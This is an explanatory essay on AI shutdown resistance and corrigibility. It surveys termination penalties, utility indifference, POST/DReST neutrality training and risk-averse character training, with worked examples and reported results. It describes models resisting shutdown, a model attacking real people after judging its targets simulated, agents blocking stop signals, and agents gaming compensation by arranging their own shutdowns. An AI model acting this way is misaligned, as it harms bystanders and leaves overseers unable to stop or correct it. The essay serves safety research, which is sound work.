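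In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recommend counting a model's bad behavior as important evidence even when its reasoning mentions a simulation. They studied a case in which Mythos 5 attempted a cyberattack on real people who had no part in its test. In simulated repeats, the model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. By the same standard, Gemini's resistance still counts as important evidence, even though its talk of puzzles helps to explain it.

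### A threat in a prompt is not a trained penalty

The delivery robot learns to avoid a penalty because each stop during training lowers its score. A language model that reads in its prompt that it may be stopped is already trained, and nothing that happens in the run changes it. The experiments with the shutdown script and the finance agent therefore vary the information the model is given about q and V, rather than training it with different values of P.

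Ordinary training may give models a reason to resist shutdown even without a penalty for being stopped. If an unfinished task earns no reward, a model that learns from rewards has a reason to keep working until it is done, which Lu and colleagues suggest as one possible cause of shutdown resistance. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (Davaripour, 2026) reports a 2023 finding by Perez and colleagues that language models expressed a stronger preference for avoiding shutdown after more training on human feedback. That study used questionnaires and did not vary a penalty for being stopped during training.

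No published experiment appears to have varied a termination penalty in training and then measured how an agent responds to shutdown. Tennenholtz and colleagues came close when they added a termination penalty to their method for simulated drivers. They found that the penalty made little difference to how well the agents drove, but they did not measure whether the agents would interfere with being stopped.

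*Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) trained language models toward self-preservation, using example texts that argue against shutdown because it would lose accumulated context and unfinished work. The researchers tested the models in 36 conversations about shutdown, replacement and similar events. The version trained on rewritten answers defended its continued operation most strongly. In one conversation it scored 8 out of 10 for self-preservation, although it neither refused nor deceived anyone. This shows that imitation can teach a model to argue for staying on, whereas a penalty would have to produce that behavior without examples.

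For a direct test, researchers could train four copies of one language model on the same computer tasks. Some runs would end when the model caused an irreversible failure, such as deleting a user's only copy of a file, some when the operator stopped it, and some when it reached a time limit. The copies would differ only in which endings were penalized.

| Copy | Irreversible failure | Operator's stop | Time limit |
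|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | −P | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | −P | 0 |
| D | −P | −P | −P |

The researchers would then give each copy a chance to block a genuine shutdown, both during a task and after finishing one. If the theory carries over to language models, C and D should resist more than A, even after finishing the task. B should be more careful with files than A, but no harder to stop once it has finished.

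During training, whether the operator stops the agent would have to depend on what the agent does. If the stops came at random and the agent could not affect them, the penalty would lower every policy's score equally and the agent would learn nothing from it. But the agent should not be able to tamper with the switch until the final test. Otherwise training would reward tampering, and the test would show only that the agent repeats what it was rewarded for, not whether a penalty for being stopped leads it to discover tampering by itself.

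The researchers would also need to vary the size of P. Training systems that compare several attempts at a task often rescale the rewards to a standard spread, which can hide the difference between a small P and a large one. Suppose seven of eight attempts succeed and earn 1 point, and the operator stops the eighth. After rescaling, the stopped attempt scores about −2.6 whether P is 10 or 10,000, so the researchers would have to turn rescaling off.

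The comparison would also need many tests. If one copy resisted in 1% of tests and the other in 2%, the researchers would need about 2,300 independent tests of each copy to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

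## Can an agent be careful about ruin and indifferent to being stopped?

A designer can penalize destruction and adjust the rest of the objective so that the agent neither gains nor loses when someone stops it. In theory, the agent is then careful about ruin and indifferent to shutdown. But such an agent may also fail to maintain its off switch, and some versions make it ignore accidents too. A separate proposal makes agents risk-averse about money, so that resisting people seems too risky to them.

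### Paying the agent to stop

An agent gains nothing by preventing a stop if V + P in the earlier formula is zero. The penalty P then equals −V, so the agent receives exactly the utility it would lose by stopping. Stuart Armstrong proposed this design, known as utility indifference, and Soares and colleagues analysed it in 2015. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a correcting term that varies so that staying on and shutting down always have the same expected utility.

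At γ = 0.999, the delivery robot on the safe route would receive 4,038 points when the dispatcher switched it off. If the safe route closed and the robot's future became worth −549 points, it would lose 549 points when switched off. It has no reason to interfere with the switch in either case.

Compensation also preserves the robot's caution about the crowd, because a risk of being stopped otherwise works like extra discounting. Suppose that at every step there is a 0.05% chance that the dispatcher switches the robot off for good. Without compensation, the robot expects fewer future deliveries and so has less to lose by being destroyed in the crowd. The penalty for destruction needed to keep it out of the crowd rises from 892 points to about 2,200. With compensation, the robot plans as if nobody will stop it, and a penalty of 892 points is enough again.

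For the same reason, the robot is indifferent to whether its switch works. If the switch breaks and a repair would lose the robot 1 point, it leaves the switch broken. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Soares and colleagues wanted an agent to tolerate shutdown, and also to tend to repair its safety measures and preserve people's ability to correct it as it changes. The compensated robot doesn't prepare for a stop either. If the dispatcher is likely to switch it off halfway across a road, the robot has no reason to wait at the kerb.

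The compensation also has to match what the robot would have earned on the day it was stopped, which is harder to estimate than an average. Suppose half of all days are worth 100 points to the robot and the other half nothing, and the designer bases the compensation on the average day when nobody stops the robot. If the robot can get itself switched off on every bad day, only good days count toward that average, so it gets 100 points every day, from work on good days and from compensation on bad ones. A robot that didn't arrange its own shutdowns would average 50.

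### Learning as if nobody interrupts

Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong looked for learning rules that interruptions do not distort. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) groups their 2016 work with other methods for agents that don't resist having their actions changed by people. According to Cullen and colleagues, Orseau and Armstrong suggest training agents with Q-learning or a modified version of the SARSA algorithm.

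Q-learning and ordinary SARSA both add the discounted value of a next action to the reward just received. Q-learning uses the best next action, while ordinary SARSA uses the one the agent actually takes, even if a person forced it.

Suppose the robot can reach a customer through a square where the dispatcher turns it back on half its visits. From there, going on to the customer is worth 100 points and being turned back is worth nothing. With γ = 0.9, SARSA values entering the square at 0.9 × 50 = 45 points, and Q-learning values it at 0.9 × 100 = 90. If a detour is worth 60 points, the SARSA robot learns to take it and so avoids the dispatcher, while the Q-learning robot keeps using the square and being interrupted.

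This protection depends on the program treating an interruption as a changed action. If the program instead records being switched off as a final state with no future reward, Q-learning learns to avoid that state, much as the lunar lander of Pronovost and colleagues learned to avoid emergency stops. Q-learning is also guaranteed to find the right values only if it keeps trying every action in every state, which is dangerous when one of the actions is fatal.

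### A robot that isn't sure what people want

In the off-switch game, a robot defers to a person because it is unsure what the person wants, so its incentive to defer shrinks as it becomes more certain. If a bad trip loses 20 points and a reliable dispatcher would stop it, waiting for the dispatcher's decision is worth 20 points multiplied by the chance that the trip is bad. That is 1 point at a 5% chance and 0.2 points at 1%. If waiting loses the robot 1 point, it stops consulting the dispatcher once it is more than 95% sure that a trip is good, even if its confidence is unjustified. The robot therefore has the least incentive to defer when it is confident but wrong, which is when a working switch is most needed.

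*Human Control* (2023) describes the general problem in three steps, without assuming that the human is rational. The AI system acts, the human may tell it to shut down, and the system then decides what to do. The system can therefore go wrong by influencing the instruction or by disobeying it. An uncertain robot has a reason to do neither, since misleading the dispatcher would make the dispatcher's decision less informative, but that reason disappears once the robot is no longer uncertain.

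### No preference between short runs and long ones

Thornley's theorem shows that even a slight preference for staying on can lead an agent to interfere with its shutdown button. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents without this preference. POST stands for Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories. A trajectory is one possible run of the agent, and its length is the number of steps before shutdown. A POST-agent has preferences between many runs of the same length but none between runs of different lengths.

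Preference here refers only to behavior. An agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X over Y, and it lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random.

The POST-agent's lack of preference between shorter and longer runs differs from ordinary indifference, which disappears when one option improves slightly. Thornley compares it to a person who picks at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and still does so when the mint has chocolate chips, despite always preferring mint with chips to plain mint. The POST-agent goes further, because it would not prefer the longer run however much that run improved.

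Thornley expects this to be easier to train than an aversion to resisting shutdown. Whether an action counts as resistance depends on what people want. For example, avoiding shutdown by manipulating the user is resistance, but avoiding it by satisfying the user is not. Choosing randomly between lengths doesn't require that judgment, so it could work even in an agent with badly wrong goals, such as only making paperclips. Thornley presents the idea as a third line of defense, in case designers fail both to make agents do what people want and to make them reliably dislike resisting shutdown.

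An agent in the real world can rarely choose exactly when it will shut down. Thornley proves that POST, together with some other conditions, implies a rule called Neutrality+ for choices under uncertainty. If options X and Y allow the same set of run lengths, the agent chooses X whenever

sum over lengths l of u(X | l) > sum over lengths l of u(Y | l)

Here u(X | l) is the utility of X given that the run has length l. The probabilities of the lengths don't appear, so the agent behaves as if it could not affect them.

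Suppose the dispatcher will stop the delivery robot after either 1 trip or 10, with equal probability, and each trip earns 80 points. The robot can give up 4 points to block most of the dispatcher's signals, which cuts the chance of an early stop to 1%.

| Action | 1 trip | 10 trips | Average | Sum used by Neutrality+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the signal alone | 80 | 800 | 440 | 880 |
| Block the signal | 76 | 796 | 789 | 872 |

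Unlike an ordinary robot, a neutral one doesn't block the signal. If blocking had no downside, the two sums would be equal and the rule would not settle the choice. If losing the signal came with some other benefit, such as a quicker route along a street with no radio reception, the neutral robot would go out of the dispatcher's range without trying to resist being stopped.

One worry is that other people can exploit some agents with such gaps in their preferences, using a series of trades that leads them to pay for something they could have had for free. This might push the agents to fill in the gaps. Thornley replies that an agent can avoid being exploited by making a plan and sticking to it.

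### Rewarding variety

Cullen and colleagues train POST with a reward function called DReST, short for Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories. The agent plays a series of short runs in environments that look identical to it. It collects coins, and it can press a button that delays its shutdown. In run i, a coin worth c earns

λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here λ is a constant between 0 and 1, k is the number of available lengths, and a is how often the agent has already chosen the current length. Dividing by m, the most the agent could collect in a run of that length, makes a perfect short run earn as much as a perfect long one.

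With λ = 0.9, two lengths and 32 runs, an agent that always collects the maximum earns about 15.9 if it always chooses the long run, and averages about 32.7 if it chooses a length at random each time. Strict alternation would earn slightly more, about 32.9, so the agent must not observe or remember its earlier choices. It then can't alternate, and random choice is the best policy left. Thornley and other researchers proved that every policy that maximises this reward over more than one run chooses all lengths equally often and collects as much as possible at each length.

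In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (2024), Thornley, Roman and colleagues first tried the method on simple agents in a single gridworld. Cullen and colleagues trained larger agents on 976 gridworlds and tested them on 200 new ones. They also trained a language model on 400 written versions of the choice, each with five possible actions.

| Agent | Usefulness | Neutrality |
|---|---|---|
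| Trained with PPO | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Trained with A2C | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Language model | 1.0 | 0.96 |

Usefulness is the share of the available coin value that the agent collects, given the length it chooses. Neutrality measures how randomly the agent chooses between lengths, and reaches 1 when it chooses two lengths equally often. A score of 0.75 means choosing one length about 79% of the time, so these agents still favor one length fairly strongly. The gridworld agents were 11% (PPO) and 18% (A2C) more useful than agents trained with an ordinary reward. Cullen and colleagues suspect that random behavior made them less likely to memorize the training levels.

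A harder test let language models pay to influence when they were shut down. *Towards Shutdownable Agents Generalizing Stochastic Choice*, a summary of the work on LessWrong, reports that training cut the average probability of paying from 0.62 to 0.30 for a Qwen model and from 0.42 to 0.23 for a Llama model. Paying was the most likely choice on more than half of the prompts before training and on 1% or fewer afterwards. This is encouraging, but an agent that satisfied Neutrality+ would never pay, and these models still did so fairly often.

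Davaripour tried to change a small model's choices about shutdown without retraining it, by adjusting its internal activity whenever a detector flagged the topic. The method changed the answer from staying on to stopping in only two of 96 new shutdown scenarios, and in each of those only when the options appeared in one particular order.

### The price of neutrality

Thorstad objects in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that neutral agents give up useful work. In one example, a run lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button that adds three more. An ordinary agent presses the button and collects both coins on the grid, while a neutral one does so only half the time. The loss has no upper limit. If the long run were worth 1,000 coins and the short one 1 coin, the neutral agent would average about 500 coins and still get a perfect usefulness score.

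Thorstad compares the neutral agent to someone who decides not to pay taxes because, whether or not they go to jail, they would rather have kept the money. This person ignores how paying affects their chance of going to jail. Similarly, the agent does its best at each length but ignores its ability to change the length.

Cullen and colleagues anticipate the objection. They say total coins would better match the everyday meaning of usefulness, but to score well on that measure, the agent would have to choose the longer run every time. It would then have the kind of preference that leads to shutdown resistance.

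Neutrality+ would also keep the robot from deciding at random whether to make deliveries. The gridworld agent has to randomize because it chooses its run length outright. In a city, almost every action leaves some chance of a short run and some chance of a long one, and under Neutrality+ the robot then chooses the action that does better across lengths.

But the robot still wouldn't give up any points for a longer run. If doing a battery check that prevented breakdowns lost it 5 points, it would skip the check, even if the extra steps would earn it thousands. A designer could fix this by rewarding the check itself, as long as someone thought of the check in advance.

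### Would a neutral robot avoid the crowd?

The battery check shows that neutrality can weaken caution as well as resistance to being stopped. Thornley writes that neutral agents act roughly like a person who is certain they can't affect their chance of dying at each moment. Such a person would have little reason to look before crossing a road, except to avoid injury.

For the delivery robot, the result depends on whether destruction counts as the end of the run. Suppose the run lasts 10,000 steps, with no discounting and no penalty for destruction.

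| What destruction does | Direct route | Safe route |
|---|---|---|
| Ends the run | 90,000 | 40,000 |
| Leaves the run going, with no more reward | 8,910 | 40,000 |

In the first row, a run of 10,000 steps means the crowd never destroyed the robot, so the robot made 1,000 successful trips through it. The neutral robot ignores how unlikely this is and takes the direct route. Even a 50% chance of destruction on each trip would not change its choice. In the second row, the clock keeps running after destruction until the dispatcher's stop or a time limit. The robot stays out of the crowd because being destroyed there would leave it earning nothing for most of the run.

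The second version gives the designer the wanted combination: a robot that cares about losing its deliveries to an accident but won't give up anything to change when the dispatcher stops it. This requires the designer to define a run's length by shutdown alone and treat a destroyed robot as still in its run. Programmers make the same decision about how to classify endings when they set the `terminated` flag.

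If destruction does end the run, a penalty can restore some caution, because the agent can prefer a shutdown at step 500 to destruction at step 500. Suppose a run ends either during the first trip or much later. The dispatcher stops 1% of runs during the first trip on either route, and the crowd destroys the robot on another 1% of direct trips. Half of the short runs on the direct route end in destruction, so a penalty p lowers the average value of a short run on that route by p/2. If one trip through the crowd gains 50 points in a long run, a penalty above 100 outweighs that gain and keeps the neutral robot out of the crowd.

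That penalty is small because the rule gives short runs as much weight as long ones, even when short runs are rare. If the run could end at any of 100 later times instead of just one, the 50-point gain would count 100 times and the penalty would have to exceed 10,000.

DReST training creates another problem if destruction ends the run. A perfectly neutral agent chooses every available length equally often. If the robot could end a run early only by getting itself destroyed, the reward would encourage it to do that sometimes. This can't happen in the gridworlds of Cullen and colleagues, where only the clock and the delay button determine the length. The problem also doesn't arise when ruin leaves the agent running. An agent that deletes a user's only copy of a file continues its run, so it can learn to avoid the mistake in the usual way.

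### Caution about money

Another approach aims to make rebellion unattractive even to an agent with the wrong goals. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) describes an argument for this by Thornley and MacAskill (2026). A misaligned agent that maximises its expected resources would be too expensive to buy off, because rebellion might bring it an enormous amount. For example, it would value a 1% chance of $1 billion at $10 million. A sufficiently risk-averse agent would prefer a modest guaranteed payment.

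Thornley and MacAskill recommend constant absolute risk aversion (CARA), in which a gain of x dollars has the utility

u(x) = −exp(−αx)

The value of a gamble is then its entropic measure, with α in place of λ. With α = 0.01, a 50% chance of $100 is worth

−100 ln(0.5 × e⁻¹ + 0.5) = −100 ln(0.684), or about $38

The agent takes a sure $39 over the gamble but takes the gamble over a sure $37. A risk-neutral agent would take the gamble over any sure amount below $50.

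This utility never rises above zero, so even an infinite prize adds only a limited amount of utility. If the agent gains and loses nothing when a rebellion fails, a chance q of success is worth at most −100 ln(1 − q) dollars to it.

| Chance of success | Sure payment that beats any prize |
|---|---|
| 10% | $11 |
| 50% | $69 |
| 90% | $230 |
| 99% | $461 |
| 99.9% | $691 |

CARA also makes the agent's choices easier to judge in training. The agent's preference between two gambles doesn't depend on how much it already owns, so a designer can tell which choice is correct without knowing its other assets.

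The same caution could make the agent willing to pay more to avoid being shut down. Suppose the agent would lose $400 if someone shut it down. To remove a 1% chance of shutdown, a risk-neutral agent would pay up to $4, but the CARA agent would pay up to about $43.

Once an operator has ordered the shutdown, caution instead makes the agent less willing to resist. Suppose resisting has a 50% chance of avoiding the $400 loss and a 50% chance of raising it to $500. A risk-neutral agent resists, because its average loss falls to $250. To the CARA agent, the gamble is as bad as a sure loss of $431, so the agent accepts the $400 loss. An agent like this might do more than others to quietly prevent a shutdown in advance, but be less willing to resist one after it is ordered.

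### Training a cautious character

Dhoot and colleagues report that Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of training CARA into language models. It was unclear whether models would learn a general attitude or just how to answer one type of question. Models fine-tuned on worked answers learned a preference that carried over partially from small sums to much larger ones.

Dhoot and colleagues instead wrote a "constitution", a list of 8 to 13 first-person statements such as "I am risk-averse, not timid", along with the CARA formula. One copy of the model, the teacher, had the constitution in its prompt. A second copy, the student, did not see the constitution. It answered 960 open-ended questions about uncertain decisions and learned to respond as the teacher would. None of the questions looked like the benchmark's lists of gambles. The researchers trained four models with twelve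 versions of the constitution each.

The table shows how often each model chose the CARA option on benchmark questions where a risk-neutral agent would take a larger gamble. The student column gives the result for the best of the twelve versions.

| Model | Before training | Best student | Its teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 44% | 54% | 85% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 19% | 39% | 86% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 10% | 86% | 87% |
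| Gemma-4-31B | 14% | 91% | 88% |

The Gemma students learned almost everything they could from the prompt, while the Qwen students learned much less. Statements about who the model is worked better than rules for specific situations, and adding worked examples usually made the results worse.

Caution about money carried over to computing time. For the best Gemma-4-31B student, the share of CARA choices about hours on AI chips rose from 23% to 81%. The share barely changed for choices about a user's money and didn't change for choices about human lives. This counts as weak transfer on the benchmark, but under the constitution the model should apply its caution only to its own resources and follow a user's preferences when handling the user's money.

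The researchers also changed the format of the questions, for example by hiding the choice inside a longer document or making the model act through a software tool. Across four such formats, the best Qwen students chose the CARA option an average of 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46–57% for models trained directly on benchmark questions. This is surprising because the Qwen students had done badly on the original format. Among the Gemma models, the best directly trained version scored higher than the students.

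The Gemma-4-31B student shows that a high score can be misleading. In three of the new formats, the CARA option was the cautious one, and the student chose it every time. But it also rejected every gamble in a set of questions where the favorable gamble was the right choice, and when asked to divide a budget between a safe option and a gamble, it never put anything into the gamble. A model that always avoided risk would give the same results. The student's typical answer to the budget questions was two tokens long, so it wasn't doing the calculation its constitution required. Its teacher accepted all the favorable gambles, so training, rather than the constitution's wording, made the student too timid.

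The training also unintentionally made all four models more likely to prefer smaller immediate rewards over larger later ones. On a questionnaire, this preference rose on average from 55% to 68% for Qwen3.5-9B, 33% to 72% for Qwen3.8-27B, 25% to 43% for Gemma-4-12B and 7% to 26% for Gemma-4-31B. Training with a risk-neutral constitution produced no comparable rise, so caution itself seems to be responsible for much of it. The models may be treating delay as another kind of risk.

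If that preference also governed how a model acted, it would work like a lower discount factor. The model would lose less by being stopped, but it would also give less weight to ruin far in the future.

### Does caution bring a wish to continue?

Dhoot and colleagues gave the models 953 multiple-choice questions labeled "survival instinct". They also trained each model on three comparison constitutions: a risk-neutral one, a risk-seeking one, and one about an unrelated character who looks after a small-town mineral collection. The risk-averse figures are averages over the twelve versions.

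| Model | Before training | Risk-averse | Risk-neutral | Risk-seeking | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 48% | 64% | 69% | 50% | 36% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 69% | 74% | 79% | 57% | 61% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 68% | 78% | 80% | 56% | 60% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 79% | 73% | 76% | 27% | 64% |

The score rose after risk-averse training in three models and fell in Gemma-4-31B. Risk aversion can't be the main cause of the increases, because the risk-neutral version's score moved in the same direction in every model and was higher than the risk-averse average in all four. The increases therefore don't show that caution about resources strengthens a model's preference for continuing.

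It is unclear whether a higher survival score means a stronger or weaker expressed wish to continue. The same set of questions includes tests of wealth-seeking and power-seeking. The risk-seeking models, whose constitution includes the line "There is no such thing as enough for me", scored lowest on both tests, and the models trained as the mineral collector scored highest. This is the opposite of what the labels suggest, and it happened in all four models. The answers may have been scored in reverse, or the questions may measure something else. If the survival score is also reversed, risk-averse training weakened the expressed wish to continue in three of the four models.

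Under either reading, these results don't show that caution about money makes a model harder to stop. They also come from a questionnaire in which no model faced a real shutdown or could lose any money.

### How cautious models are without special training

Developers who want risk-averse agents may have to train the trait deliberately. *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) found that newer models have mostly moved towards risk neutrality. In its basic test, a model chooses between a 50% chance of 20 tokens in a game and a sure amount that varies from 5 to 15. GPT-4.1 valued the gamble at 7.57 tokens, GPT-5.1 at 9.29 and GPT-5.6 at 9.49. The researchers treat 9.49 as perfectly risk-neutral because of how they measure the value.

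Newer models also gave more consistent answers, apparently because they calculate the average outcome and act on it. Many did this regardless of the setting. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, was surprisingly insensitive to legal and moral constraints in the scenarios. A model that makes every decision this way might also calculate whether violating oversight is worth the risk.

Claude Opus 5 was more risk-averse than the other leading models and responded more to the setting, but its answers varied more when the researchers reworded or repeated the question. Claude Opus 5.5 was even more cautious and very often refused to choose. Mikaelson and colleagues conclude that making models larger doesn't inevitably make them risk-neutral, but worry that leading models are moving towards one extreme or the other.

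At such small stakes, the test can't distinguish a risk-neutral agent from the kind Thornley and MacAskill want. If a token is worth a dollar, a CARA agent with α = 0.01 values the 20-token gamble at $9.50, almost exactly the figure for GPT-5.6. The difference becomes clear only with larger sums. A 50% chance of $1,000 is worth $500 to a risk-neutral agent and $69 to the CARA agent. The benchmark includes larger payoffs, but all its gambles have even odds, so it doesn't test choices involving a small chance of an extreme loss, like the one the delivery robot faces at the edge of the crowd.
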